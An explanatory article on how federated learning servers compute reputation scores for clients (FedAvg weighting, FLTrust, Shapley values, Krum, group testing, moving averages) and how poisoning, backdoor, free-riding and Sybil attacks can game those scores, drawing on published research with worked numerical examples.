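# Reputation scores for federated learning clients: how they are computed, and how they are gamed

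## What is federated learning, and why keep scores on its clients?

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, or clients, may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. A server sends them the current model, each client trains it further on its own data and sends back the changes to the model, and the server combines the results. Because the data stay with the clients, the server has little to judge a client by except those changes. A reputation mechanism turns these judgements into a running score for each client. The server uses the score to decide which clients to invite, how much their work should count, what to pay them and which to remove.

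McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type would train useful models, but the text includes passwords and private messages, which is a good reason to leave it on the phone.

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round in five steps. The server picks some of the eligible clients; a phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the model's current parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output. Each client adjusts those parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors on its own data, then sends the server its update, meaning the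 change from the parameters it received. The server combines the updates. Finally, it applies the result to the shared model. Training a model for phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The rule for combining updates is the aggregation rule. The plain one, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan and colleagues:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

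Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ has after its local training in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. Since the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can be written in terms of the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

A client with 600 of the 6,000 examples in a round has a weight of one tenth. If it multiplies its update by ten, the shared model moves by that client's full original update, plus the other clients' weighted updates. The formula doesn't account for the quality of $\Delta_k$, and the client normally reports $n_k$ itself.

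### A few organisations or a great many phones

Federations come in two broad sizes. In the setting Avent and colleagues call cross-silo, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks that want a common fraud detector or hospitals that want a better diagnostic model. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the usual number within a hundred. Each client is identified by name and can take part in many rounds. The cross-device setting may involve up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for a round, 5% or more of those drop out before they finish, and any one device will probably take part in a given training task only once.

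A reputation score is useful only if the client comes back and the server recognises it. Google's system for phones deliberately prevents this recognition. The phones take part anonymously, and the server stores no log of what each one sent (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*). To keep out impostors, the system relies on attestation, a check that the device and the app are genuine. Such a check does not require user accounts. *Project Florida* (2023) describes a service that admits a device based on a certificate about its hardware, software and configuration. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) states that authenticating devices directly is incompatible with keeping them anonymous. It proposes a token that proves a device has passed the check but cannot be linked to that device, so the server has nothing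 to attach a score to.

Reputation scores therefore suit federations of organisations, and fleets of sensors, vehicles or paid volunteers' phones in which each device registers before joining. Experiments tend to resemble these settings too. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) presents a mechanism for open projects that anyone may join, but most of its tests use 20 simulated clients.

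### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed to keep each client's data private, so the server can't check a client's work by looking at its data. Hospitals and banks, for example, may have legal or contractual duties not to share records. An update can also reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that with a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This protects the clients but prevents the server from directly scoring individual updates.

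Even when the server sees each update, it is hard to spot bad ones by comparing them with the rest, because honest clients rarely hold similar data. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples amount to random draws from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. For example, people who write the same words differ in slant and stroke width, and photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos. Two people may label the same sentence differently, and one client may hold a thousand times as much data as another.

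In an early experiment, McMahan and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, with 600 images each. When they shuffled the images first, one of their networks reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. When they sorted the images by digit, so that most clients had examples of only two digits, the same network with the same settings took 229 rounds. Every client was honest, but a client that has only threes and eights will pull the model towards those digits, and its update will look unlike one from a client with ones and sevens.

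An unusual update may come from an attacker, or from the one clinic that treats a rare disease. Avent and colleagues warn that models can discard updates far from the median, and that a long tail of ordinary users may look like noise. Nearly every method of scoring clients eventually has trouble telling unusual but honest clients from attackers.

### The kinds of bad client

Poisoning means sending updates that damage the model or plant a chosen error in it. A simple method is label-flipping, in which the client trains as instructed but on data with wrong labels, such as pictures of sevens marked as ones. Its update then teaches the model to misread sevens. An attacker with full control of the client can skip the data and write the update directly. Avent and colleagues suspected that this is the stronger attack, since the attacker can send any update that false data would produce, and perhaps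 others that no data would produce.

Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse at everything. For example, a client could compute its honest update and send it with the sign reversed, which would undo a little of the model's learning in each round. A backdoor is meant to cause errors only on certain inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model calls a green car a bird whenever the mark is present, but it handles ordinary pictures well, so testing it on those would not reveal the attack.

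A free-rider wants the model, or the payment, without doing the training, but isn't trying to damage the model. It might return the parameters it received with a little random noise added. When the clients are organisations, the free-rider may be a business competitor of the others, which gives them a reason to hold back their best data.

Low quality can also be accidental, as when a cheap camera takes blurred pictures or a user taps "not relevant" by mistake. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019), one of the early proposals for client reputation, adds the example of phones that are short of power or moving too fast to do the job properly. Such failures generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. A score does not distinguish careless clients from malicious ones. In that paper's scheme, a "lazy" client that trained on only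 part of its data and a client that poisoned the model both receive a negative mark.

### What a reputation adds to a filter

A server can defend itself without reputation scores by examining the updates in each round, dropping the suspicious ones, and keeping no record of who sent them. Kang and colleagues objected that the server may then select the same bad client again for the next task. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, make the same distinction between one-off anomaly detection and long-term records that inform later decisions. Reputation systems came from online markets such as eBay and Amazon, where buyers rated sellers they would never meet, and from file-sharing networks, where users wanted to avoid peers that served corrupt files. People supplied most of those ratings, whereas in federated learning the server usually computes the scores from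 the clients' updates.

A client's record helps because the result of a single round is unreliable. In one test by Bouchiha and Blanc, with clothing images, non-IID data and a backdoor attack, their filter caught about 97% of the malicious clients but also rejected about a quarter of the honest ones. At those rates, one rejection is weak evidence. If the filter's mistakes fell at random, then over 20 rounds a client that attacked every time would collect about 19 rejections and an honest client about 5. But the mistakes may not be random. If the filter wrongly rejects a client because its data are unusual, it will probably do so again, and keeping a record then reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

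A server that keeps scores across rounds can even identify an attacker that it couldn't identify from any single round. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. If the shared model is markedly worse after a round, the server cuts the reputation of everyone who took part. After a good round, it raises the participants' reputations slightly, up to a maximum of 1. An honest client in the same round as an attacker takes the same cut, but recovers through later good rounds. The attacker is present in every bad round, so its reputation and its chance of being selected keep falling. This works only while bad rounds are uncommon, because if there are enough attackers to spoil most rounds, honest clients' reputations fall too.

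Another gain is that the server can act before training starts. A filter deals with an update that has already arrived, from a client that already has the model. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) instead builds reputation into the choice of clients, where it makes up 30% of a selection score; the remainder depends on hardware (40%), spare capacity (20%) and network delay (10%). The effect is to push unreliable clients down the list, though not necessarily off it. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a client with no reputation at all but a perfect machine scores 0.7, and beats a client of perfect reputation with middling hardware, load and delay, which scores 0.65. The same system uses reputation a second time in the average, replacing the FedAvg weight $n_k/n$ with

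$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}$$

where $r_k$ is the reputation of client $k$. Of two clients with equal amounts of data and reputations of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would supply nine tenths of the result.

A record also gives the organisers a basis for rewarding participants. Avent and colleagues mention paying them money or giving each one a version of the model whose quality matches its contribution, which would leave a free-rider with a poor model.

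### Identity, round score, reputation, consequence

All of these mechanisms follow one chain. The server ties an update to an identity, gives the update a round score, folds that score into the client's reputation, and lets the reputation decide some consequence. Two systems seven years apart fill in the links differently. (The task publisher in the first is the party that commissions the model, and it does the work of the server.)

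| Link | Kang and colleagues | Bouchiha and Blanc |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The client sends its identity with a request to join, and the task publisher validates it | The client subscribes to a task, possibly with a deposit |
| Round score | The publisher checks computing time against data size and looks for poisoning | A filter accepts or rejects the update, and the server also measures how far it lies from the others |
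| Reputation | The publisher combines its own past dealings with the opinions of other publishers | The server keeps a moving average within each task and a second one across tasks |
| Consequence | Only clients above a threshold take part; rewards depend on data and behaviour | Reputation affects the client's influence inside the filter and its selection for later tasks |

The other three links depend on the first. An identity is the label under which the server keeps a client's record, and a credential is the secret the client uses to prove that the label is its own. The label may be an account with a password or a central login; *Enhancing trust by a Keycloak-Flower integration for federated machine learning* proposes adding such an account system for healthcare organisations. It may be a device number, which is convenient but proves little, because anyone who learns the number can use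 it. Or it may rely on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The client signs a message with the private key, which it keeps secret, and the server checks the signature with the public key, which the client has given it. *Authenticate SuperNodes*, a guide for the widely used federated learning framework Flower, describes each client signing the current time so that an eavesdropper cannot replay an old message.

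Federated learning systems differ in who issues or approves clients' keys. By default, Flower verifies signatures but lets any client connect. In its stricter mode, an administrator must first register each public key, and a client that the administrator removes can return only with a new key pair. In NVIDIA's FLARE framework, a project administrator gives every participant a "startup kit" containing a certificate and a private key, and the system's security depends on how carefully people handle those kits. For sensors, *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) has an authority sign each device's public key, and the device then registers once before it contributes anything. In all these systems, a valid signature shows that the sender holds the key, but not that the sender is still the party that earned the reputation.

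An attacker can target any link. One person may register many clients (a Sybil attack), replace an identity that has a bad record with a new one, or steal the credential of a client in good standing. A client may earn good round scores by imitating useful work. It may also behave well for months and then exploit the trust it has earned; Bouchiha and Blanc single out this gradual accumulation of trust as a weakness of earlier schemes. If a reputation includes other parties' opinions, as it does for Kang and colleagues, those parties can lie. An attacker can also harm the model without poisoning anything, by using a false record to get an honest hospital excluded so that the model no longer learns from that hospital's patients.

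## How does a server judge a single update?

A reputation starts with a round score, the number the server gives a client for one update. The server can trust what the client reports about its data, test the update on the server's own data, calculate how much worse the model would be without the client, or compare the update with those from other clients. These methods differ widely in the resources they need, and they often rank the same clients differently.

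### Taking the client's word

The simplest score is one the client reports itself, such as the data size that FedAvg uses as a weight. The server needs no data and does no work to get it. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts the published scoring methods into families, and its self-reporting family also includes schemes that use a client's stated bandwidth or its own estimate of its data quality.

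A client can lie about how many records it has. Even an honest count has limits, because 5,000 mislabelled records count for as much as 5,000 good ones. Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection*, note that model quality often does not scale linearly with the amount of data, particularly when the data are non-IID or of uneven quality.

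### Testing the update on the server's own data

A server with a validation set can judge a client's update by adding it to the shared model and testing the result. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) presents CFFL, a system that bases each client's reputation on the accuracy of that client's model on such a set. The reputation determines how good a version of the shared model the client receives as its reward.

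Other methods use the same test as a filter. Under Reject on Negative Influence, the server compares the model with and without an update and drops the update if performance falls by more than a set amount. Zeno, one of the filters that Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested, uses loss, a measure of the model's error, instead of accuracy:

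$$\text{score}_k = L(w_t) - L(w_t + \Delta_k) - \rho\,\lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the server's data, so the first two terms give the improvement due to client $k$. The last term penalizes large updates, with strength $\rho$. The server decides in advance how many bad clients to allow for, drops that many of the lowest-scoring updates, and averages the rest.

These tests take little compute, about one evaluation per client per round. The validation data they need can be harder to get. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020), which presents the later system RFFL, counts the extra dataset as a drawback of CFFL, even though CFFL outperformed RFFL in some of the paper's tests. Xu and colleagues go further and call the assumption of a clean validation set impractical.

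A validation set also can't measure how an update affects cases the set leaves out. If it has no cases of a rare disease, a clinic that specialises in that disease gets no credit for teaching the model to recognise it. Similarly, the test won't detect a backdoor if its pictures lack the trigger. A client with only threes and eights may do badly on a test covering all ten digits, although its examples would be useful in combination with other clients' data.

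The server can also train on its data instead of testing with them. In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server collects a small, clean "root dataset" of perhaps 100 examples, and in every round it trains on them as a client would. This gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score depends on the angle between its update and the server's:

$$TS_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

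The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two updates. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. FLTrust replaces negative values with zero because an opposed update would otherwise still affect the average. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, so that no client gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages them using the trust scores as weights. It leaves its own update out of the average because that update, with a trust score of 1 and only a small dataset behind it, could outweigh those of honest clients.

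FLTrust adds no work for the clients, and the server only trains on a few examples and makes one comparison per client. Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a dataset of this kind. Because the server computes the reference alone, even a majority of malicious clients can't directly change it. In one test by Cao and colleagues on handwritten digits, 60% of the clients colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust, and the resulting model had a 4% error rate, the same as FedAvg with no attack. But the method depends on the root data being reasonably similar to the clients' data as a whole. Also, an honest client gets a score of zero if its update is at right angles to the server's.

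### What would the model lose without this client?

A client's update may look excellent alone and still add little to what the others have sent. To measure what it adds, the server can combine different sets of updates and test each combination. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy of the model that combines the updates of the clients in group $S$. The leave-one-out score of client $i$ in a group $N$ is

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

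or the accuracy with everyone minus the accuracy with everyone except $i$. For a round of ten clients the server needs eleven tests.

Suppose there are two clients, A and B. Accuracy is 0.10 with neither update, 0.60 with A's alone, 0.50 with B's alone and 0.70 with both. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and B a score of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. These scores add up to 0.30, but the two updates together raised accuracy by 0.60, so the scores account for only half of the improvement.

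The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, accounts for how a client's contribution depends on which other clients have already joined. If clients join one at a time and each gets credit for the accuracy it adds on arrival, a client's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

| | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first, then B | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
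| B joins first, then A | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out (joining last) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The two methods give different scores because A and B partly teach the model the same things. Alone, A adds 0.50 and B adds 0.40, a total of 0.90, but together they add only 0.60. The other 0.30 is overlap, improvement that either client could have supplied. Leave-one-out gives neither client credit for the overlap, because removing one leaves the other to provide it. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, adding 0.15 to each score. If two clients had identical, valuable data, both could have leave-one-out scores of zero, and a server that removed both for that reason would lose everything their data contributed.

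For $K$ clients the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total gain, clients that contribute equally to every group score equally, a client that never adds anything scores zero, and scores based on two measures of performance can be added together. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) consider the last property of little practical use in federated learning, where clients' updates interact non-linearly.

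The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 20 clients there are $2^{20}$ groups, or just over a million, and strictly speaking the server would have to train a separate model for each. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 clients and adds that sampling methods still need thousands of evaluations.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, proposed a cheaper version, the federated Shapley value or FedSV. The server already has the updates of everyone selected for the round, so it can combine them in different ways and test the results without any new training. If $I_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, and $v_t(S)$ is the accuracy after applying only the updates from $S$ in that round, then

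$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{|I_t|} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)}{\binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}}$$

A client that the server didn't select gets zero for the round, and each client's total score is the sum of its scores over all rounds. With ten clients in a round, there are 1,024 combinations to test, so the 25 rounds Wang and colleagues ran on handwritten digits would need about 25,600 tests.

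For larger rounds, the server can sample random joining orders instead of testing every combination. Wang and colleagues give a formula for how many orders guarantee a given precision. To have a 95% chance that every score in a round of ten is within 0.05 of its exact value, the server needs about 4,800 orders of ten tests each. That is about 48,000 tests, compared with 1,024 for the exact answer. At that precision, sampling starts to need fewer tests than the exact method at around 17 clients per round. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and in practice people use far fewer samples. GTG-Shapley, a widely used approximation, also skips rounds in which the model barely improved and stops working through an order once further clients make little difference.

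FedSV was better than leave-one-out at finding bad clients in several of Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they gave 20 of 100 clients some wrong labels, the two methods did about equally well on IID data, but FedSV did better on non-IID data. FedSV was also better at finding clients that were planting a backdoor, though some honest clients also scored low when the data was non-IID.

Its main weakness is that a client's score depends on when the server selects it. The scores in each round add up to that round's improvement, and models improve fastest at the beginning, so a client selected early shares in a larger total than an equally good client selected late. Wang and colleagues could separate noisy clients from clean ones much more easily after rescaling each round's scores to a common size, but then the scores no longer added up to the total gain. They also found that with non-IID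 data, clients selected only a few times were more likely to end up with negative totals. Two clients with identical data can thus have different scores because the server happened to select one more often. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) also warns that FedSV may introduce unfairness.

A reputation system can use a client's Shapley value for a round directly as the round score. Fei and colleagues do this in a system where organisations bid for a place in each round. The server compares each client's Shapley value with the price the client asked, and updates the client's reputation accordingly.

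### Comparing clients with each other

All the methods so far except self-reporting require the server to have suitable data. A server without such data can compare the updates with one another, often by computing the cosine similarity between each client's update and the average of all the updates. This takes one short calculation per client.

Suppose three clients send the updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). (Real updates have millions of numbers.) If the server weights them equally, the average is (0.27, 0.20). The first and third updates cancel out, so the average points in the same direction as the second. Their cosine similarities to the average are 0.8, 1 and −0.8.

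The second client gets a perfect score because its update points in the same direction as the group's average, whether or not it improves the model. It would get the same score if (0.8, 0.6) were the direction of a backdoor and (1, 0) the direction that would improve accuracy. If two more clients sent (−1, 0), that update's similarity to the average would rise from −0.8 to 0.89, while the first client's would fall from 0.8 to −0.89, even though the first client's update would be just as useful as before. With FLTrust, if the server's own update were (1, 0), the trust scores would be 1, 0.8 and 0 however many clients sent (−1, 0).

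Agreement is still useful evidence when most clients are honest and have similar data, because the average is then probably a good update, but it's much weaker evidence when honest clients differ. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues add that two models can look closely aligned by this measure but behave very differently, because a cosine doesn't reflect an update's size or which parameters matter most.

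Krum uses distance instead of direction. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. A low score is good. The server uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest; in Multi-Krum, it averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. The three updates above are too few to allow for an attacker, but with $f = 0$ each has one nearest neighbour. The first two updates then score 0.4 each and (−1, 0) scores 3.6, so the server would ignore (−1, 0).

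To use Krum, the server must guess the number of attackers and compare every pair of updates, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients. An honest client with unusual data may have no near neighbours, while malicious clients can help each other by sending nearly identical updates. Cao and colleagues report that an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%. Later sections cover how clients forge good scores and FoolsGold, a method that treats too much similarity as suspicious.

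### How far do the scores agree?

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared several scores with a Shapley value computed from each round's updates. They used four image datasets, each divided unevenly among nine clients, and measured how closely each score's ranking of the clients matched the Shapley ranking (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset, and 0.00 to 0.21 for cosine similarity. Leave-one-out matched Shapley less closely when there were more clients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its correlation fell from 0.79 with six clients to 0.43 with fifteen.

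One might conclude that cosine scores are nearly worthless, but Pejo and colleagues reached almost the opposite result. They split CIFAR-10 evenly among five clients and replaced a growing share of each client's labels with random ones, so the right ranking was known in advance. Averaged over ten runs with FedAvg, the scores were:

| Share of labels randomised | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
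| Cosine-based score | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |

The cosine score ranked the clients correctly. GTG-Shapley gave its highest score to a client with three quarters of its labels randomised, and its scores differed more between runs than between clients. Its standard deviations across runs were 0.025 to 0.057, compared with 0.001 or less for the cosine score.

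The difference in data probably explains some of this. In the study by Pejo and colleagues, clients had similar data apart from the wrong labels, and agreement with the average should work best under those conditions. The studies also differ in that Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compare whole models, while Pejo and colleagues compare updates. Whole models all start from the same parameters, so they look alike whatever the client has done. Finally, a high correlation with estimated Shapley values is weaker evidence if the estimates are inaccurate.

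The scores also disagreed when clients held unequal amounts of data. When one of the five clients held 51% of the data and another held 6%, their cosine scores were 0.56 and 0.05, close to their shares of the data, but their GTG-Shapley scores were 0.19 and 0.20. The cosine scores may follow data share because FedAvg gives the largest client so much weight that the average resembles its update. Payments proportional to the cosine scores would have given the large client more than ten times as much as the small one, while payments proportional to the GTG-Shapley scores would have been about equal.

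The aggregation rule can also change the scores. Pejo and colleagues made one of five clients train on wrong labels. This client's GTG-Shapley score was 0.192 with FedAvg, near the bottom, but 0.210 with Zeno, the highest of the five. They suggest that Zeno, a robust rule, had already limited the damage, so the bad update no longer looked harmful in the Shapley tests. A server that adds a robust rule may therefore make its own scores less informative. When the server used Krum, the clients with the most random labels also got higher cosine scores than the clean client.

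*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) treats this instability as noise to average away. The server picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training many times and averages each client's Shapley score over the runs. The paper compares this with taking one run from each of eight standard rules. In one setting with CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of a client's share fell from 0.067 to 0.007. The method reduced the variation in 94% of 324 scenarios and brought the average closer to the "true" contributions in 85%.

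The method takes a lot of compute, since each sample is a complete training run and the experiments used 30 per scenario. Geimer and colleagues also judged accuracy by a debatable standard. They treated each client's share of the data as its true contribution, a number the client could simply have reported. More consistent scores are an improvement, but they can still miss what makes a client valuable.

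A client's score also depends on which qualities of the model the server tests. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored the same clients on four of them: accuracy, equal treatment of different groups, stability when inputs contain random noise, and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. With 20 clients, the accuracy rankings were almost unrelated to the other three (correlations between −0.08 and 0.08). With four clients, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. A hospital whose patient data makes the model fairer could get a poor reputation if the server scores only accuracy.

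Small differences between clients' scores deserve little weight. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) points out that when clients contribute about equally, tiny changes in their scores can reorder them. Averaging over rounds, described in the next section, smooths out chance variation but doesn't determine which quality the server should measure.

### Scoring clients whose updates are hidden

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most of these methods need. The server can still test the combined model, and it can infer something about individual clients if it has results from different groups of them.

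The simplest approach is to hold everyone in a group responsible for its result, as *Fast, Private, and Protected* does. Before each round, the server sends the current model to a sample of clients, who report its loss on their own data, so no validation set is necessary. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last accepted model, the server discards the round, returns to the accepted model and updates the reputation $r_c$ of everyone who trained:

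$$r_c \leftarrow 0.85\, r_c \quad \text{after a bad round}, \qquad r_c \leftarrow \min(1,\ 1.2\, r_c) \quad \text{after a good one}$$

In the main experiment, the server chose six of twelve clients to train in each round, so one attacker among the six made the five honest clients lose 15% of their reputation and their work from that round. The server is also more likely to sample clients with high reputations, so a penalised client waits a little longer on average for a chance to recover.

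Reputation recovers quickly at these settings, although the design calls for gradual recovery. Since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, a client that had full reputation before a bad round regains it after one good round. This keeps the penalty for honest clients low. In the experiment, their reputations stayed at 0.85 or above, while the attacker's stayed around 0.05. Falling that far from 1 would take about 18 consecutive bad rounds, but an attacker that spoiled only every second round it trained in would never drop below 0.85. An attack that raised the loss by 20% would pass as a good round and raise the attacker's reputation.

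Quality Inference scores clients by comparing how much the model improves from round to round. Improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so if a round improves the model more than the round before, the server gives that round's participants +1 and the previous round's participants −1. If a round doesn't improve the model at all, its participants get −1. A single mark is weak evidence about any one client, but the server selects new clients at random each round, so over time bad clients should collect more minus marks than good ones. The method fails when every client takes part in every round, as is common when the clients are organisations, because then they all get the same marks.

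FedGT solves this by dividing the clients into overlapping groups within one round. Each group uses secure aggregation separately, and the server tests each group's combined model. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, illustrate it with five clients in three groups:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Group 2 | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
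| Group 3 | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Each client belongs to a different combination of groups. If there is one attacker and the tests are reliable, the pattern of failures identifies the attacker. For example, if only group 1 fails, the attacker is C, and if only groups 2 and 3 fail, it is E. But if all three fail, the cause could be D alone or A and B together. Because patterns can be ambiguous and the tests can be wrong, FedGT uses the results to estimate how likely each client is to be malicious.

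Xhemrishi and colleagues combined the two ideas, applying the marks of Quality Inference to FedGT's groups over 20 rounds. They tested 15 clients and measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the server flags every attacker and nobody else. With five attackers and IID photographs from CIFAR-10, the combined method scored 0.98 and cosine similarity 1.00. With non-IID photographs, the combined method scored 0.84 and cosine similarity 0.57, even though cosine similarity had access to the individual updates. FedGT alone, repeated over many rounds, scored 0.50.

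The combined method also ranked clients fairly well. When the researchers randomised different shares of the clients' labels, its ranking correlated with the true order at 0.94 for IID photographs and 0.79 for non-IID ones, compared with 0.996 and 0.61 for leave-one-out.

The server learns more this way than from a single sum over all clients, so the clients give up some privacy. They lose more when the process is repeated, because each client's model changes little between rounds late in training. A server that used different groups each round might combine their results to isolate one client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to choose groups that prevent this.

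The clients can instead score themselves. Each client knows its own update and the new shared model, so it can subtract its update from the combined one and compute its own leave-one-out score. It can also add its update to the old model and measure the improvement. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' Fair-Private score averages the two results, then rescales them so that all clients' scores add up to the shared model's performance. In the two-client example above, A's average before rescaling is (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35, and B's is 0.25, exactly their Shapley values. With more clients the match is only approximate, but in the nine-client tests the correlation with Shapley was 0.89 to 0.94. Each client has to run only a few tests, but the server must share its test data with the clients and rely on scores they compute for themselves.

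Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a second score, Everybody-Else, to keep clients from scoring themselves. Each client reports how well the other clients perform together without it, and how much they improve on what it can do alone. The server computes client $i$'s score from every report except $i$'s own. Everybody-Else ranked clients about as well as Fair-Private, but it gives credit to clients that contribute nothing. In an example with three clients whose true contributions are 0, 1 and 2, the scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so a free-rider would get a quarter of a reward divided in proportion to the scores.

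A client can't raise its own Everybody-Else score directly, but it can lower its rivals' scores by reporting that they did badly. In a test with six clients, each client's reports determined between 13% and 31% of every other client's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest taking the median of the reports instead of the average, which would limit the effect of a single liar.

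## How do many rounds of judgements become a reputation?

Most reputation mechanisms either keep a running average of a client's round scores or count its good and bad rounds to estimate how likely the next one is to be good. The designer must also decide where a newcomer starts, how quickly old results fade, whether bad results count for more than good ones, and how much of a score carries over to the next task.

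### The moving average

The commonest rule mixes the old reputation with the latest round score:

$$r_t = a\, r_{t-1} + (1-a)\, s_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the client's reputation after round $t$, $s_t$ is its round score, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. With $a = 0.95$, a client at 0.80 falls to 0.76 after a score of 0 and rises to 0.81 after a score of 1. The server stores only one number per client, but every past score still has some influence:

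$$r_t = a^t r_0 + (1-a)\left(s_t + a\, s_{t-1} + a^2 s_{t-2} + \dots\right)$$

Each score has $a$ times the weight of the one after it. At $a = 0.95$, a score loses half its weight in about 14 rounds.

The same formula gives the time it takes to remove a bad client. If every round score is 0, the reputation after $n$ rounds is $a^n r_0$, which is below a threshold $\theta$ once

$$n > \frac{\ln(\theta / r_0)}{\ln a}$$

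RFFL, the system in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, uses $a = 0.95$ and a threshold of $1/(3N)$ for $N$ clients. With ten clients, an equal share of reputation is 0.10 and the threshold is about 0.033. Under the formula, the client falls below the threshold after 22 rounds.

A smaller $a$ shortens the wait but makes the reputation less stable. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the reputation divided by that of the round scores, which is $\sqrt{(1-a)/(1+a)}$ if the scores vary independently.

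| Weight on the past, $a$ | Rounds of zero scores to fall from 0.10 to below 0.033 | Fluctuation compared with a single score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 11 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 58% |

Suppose a filter accepts an honest client's update in three rounds out of four, and the server scores each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. The client's reputation will average 0.75. It typically differs from that average by about 0.07 at $a = 0.95$, but by 0.25 at $a = 0.5$, where it would often fall below a threshold of 0.5.

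In RFFL's own tests, free-riders fell below the threshold within 5 rounds, much sooner than 22. They were sending random numbers, and a random update with many parameters is almost at right angles to the average, so their cosine scores were close to 0. Their reputations fell faster because the server rescales all the reputations after each round to add up to one. Suppose nine clients score 0.8 and a free-rider scores 0. Before rescaling, the reputations add up to 0.95 + 0.05 × 7.2 = 1.31. The free-rider's share is therefore multiplied by 0.95/1.31, or 0.73, in each round, and is below 0.033 after four.

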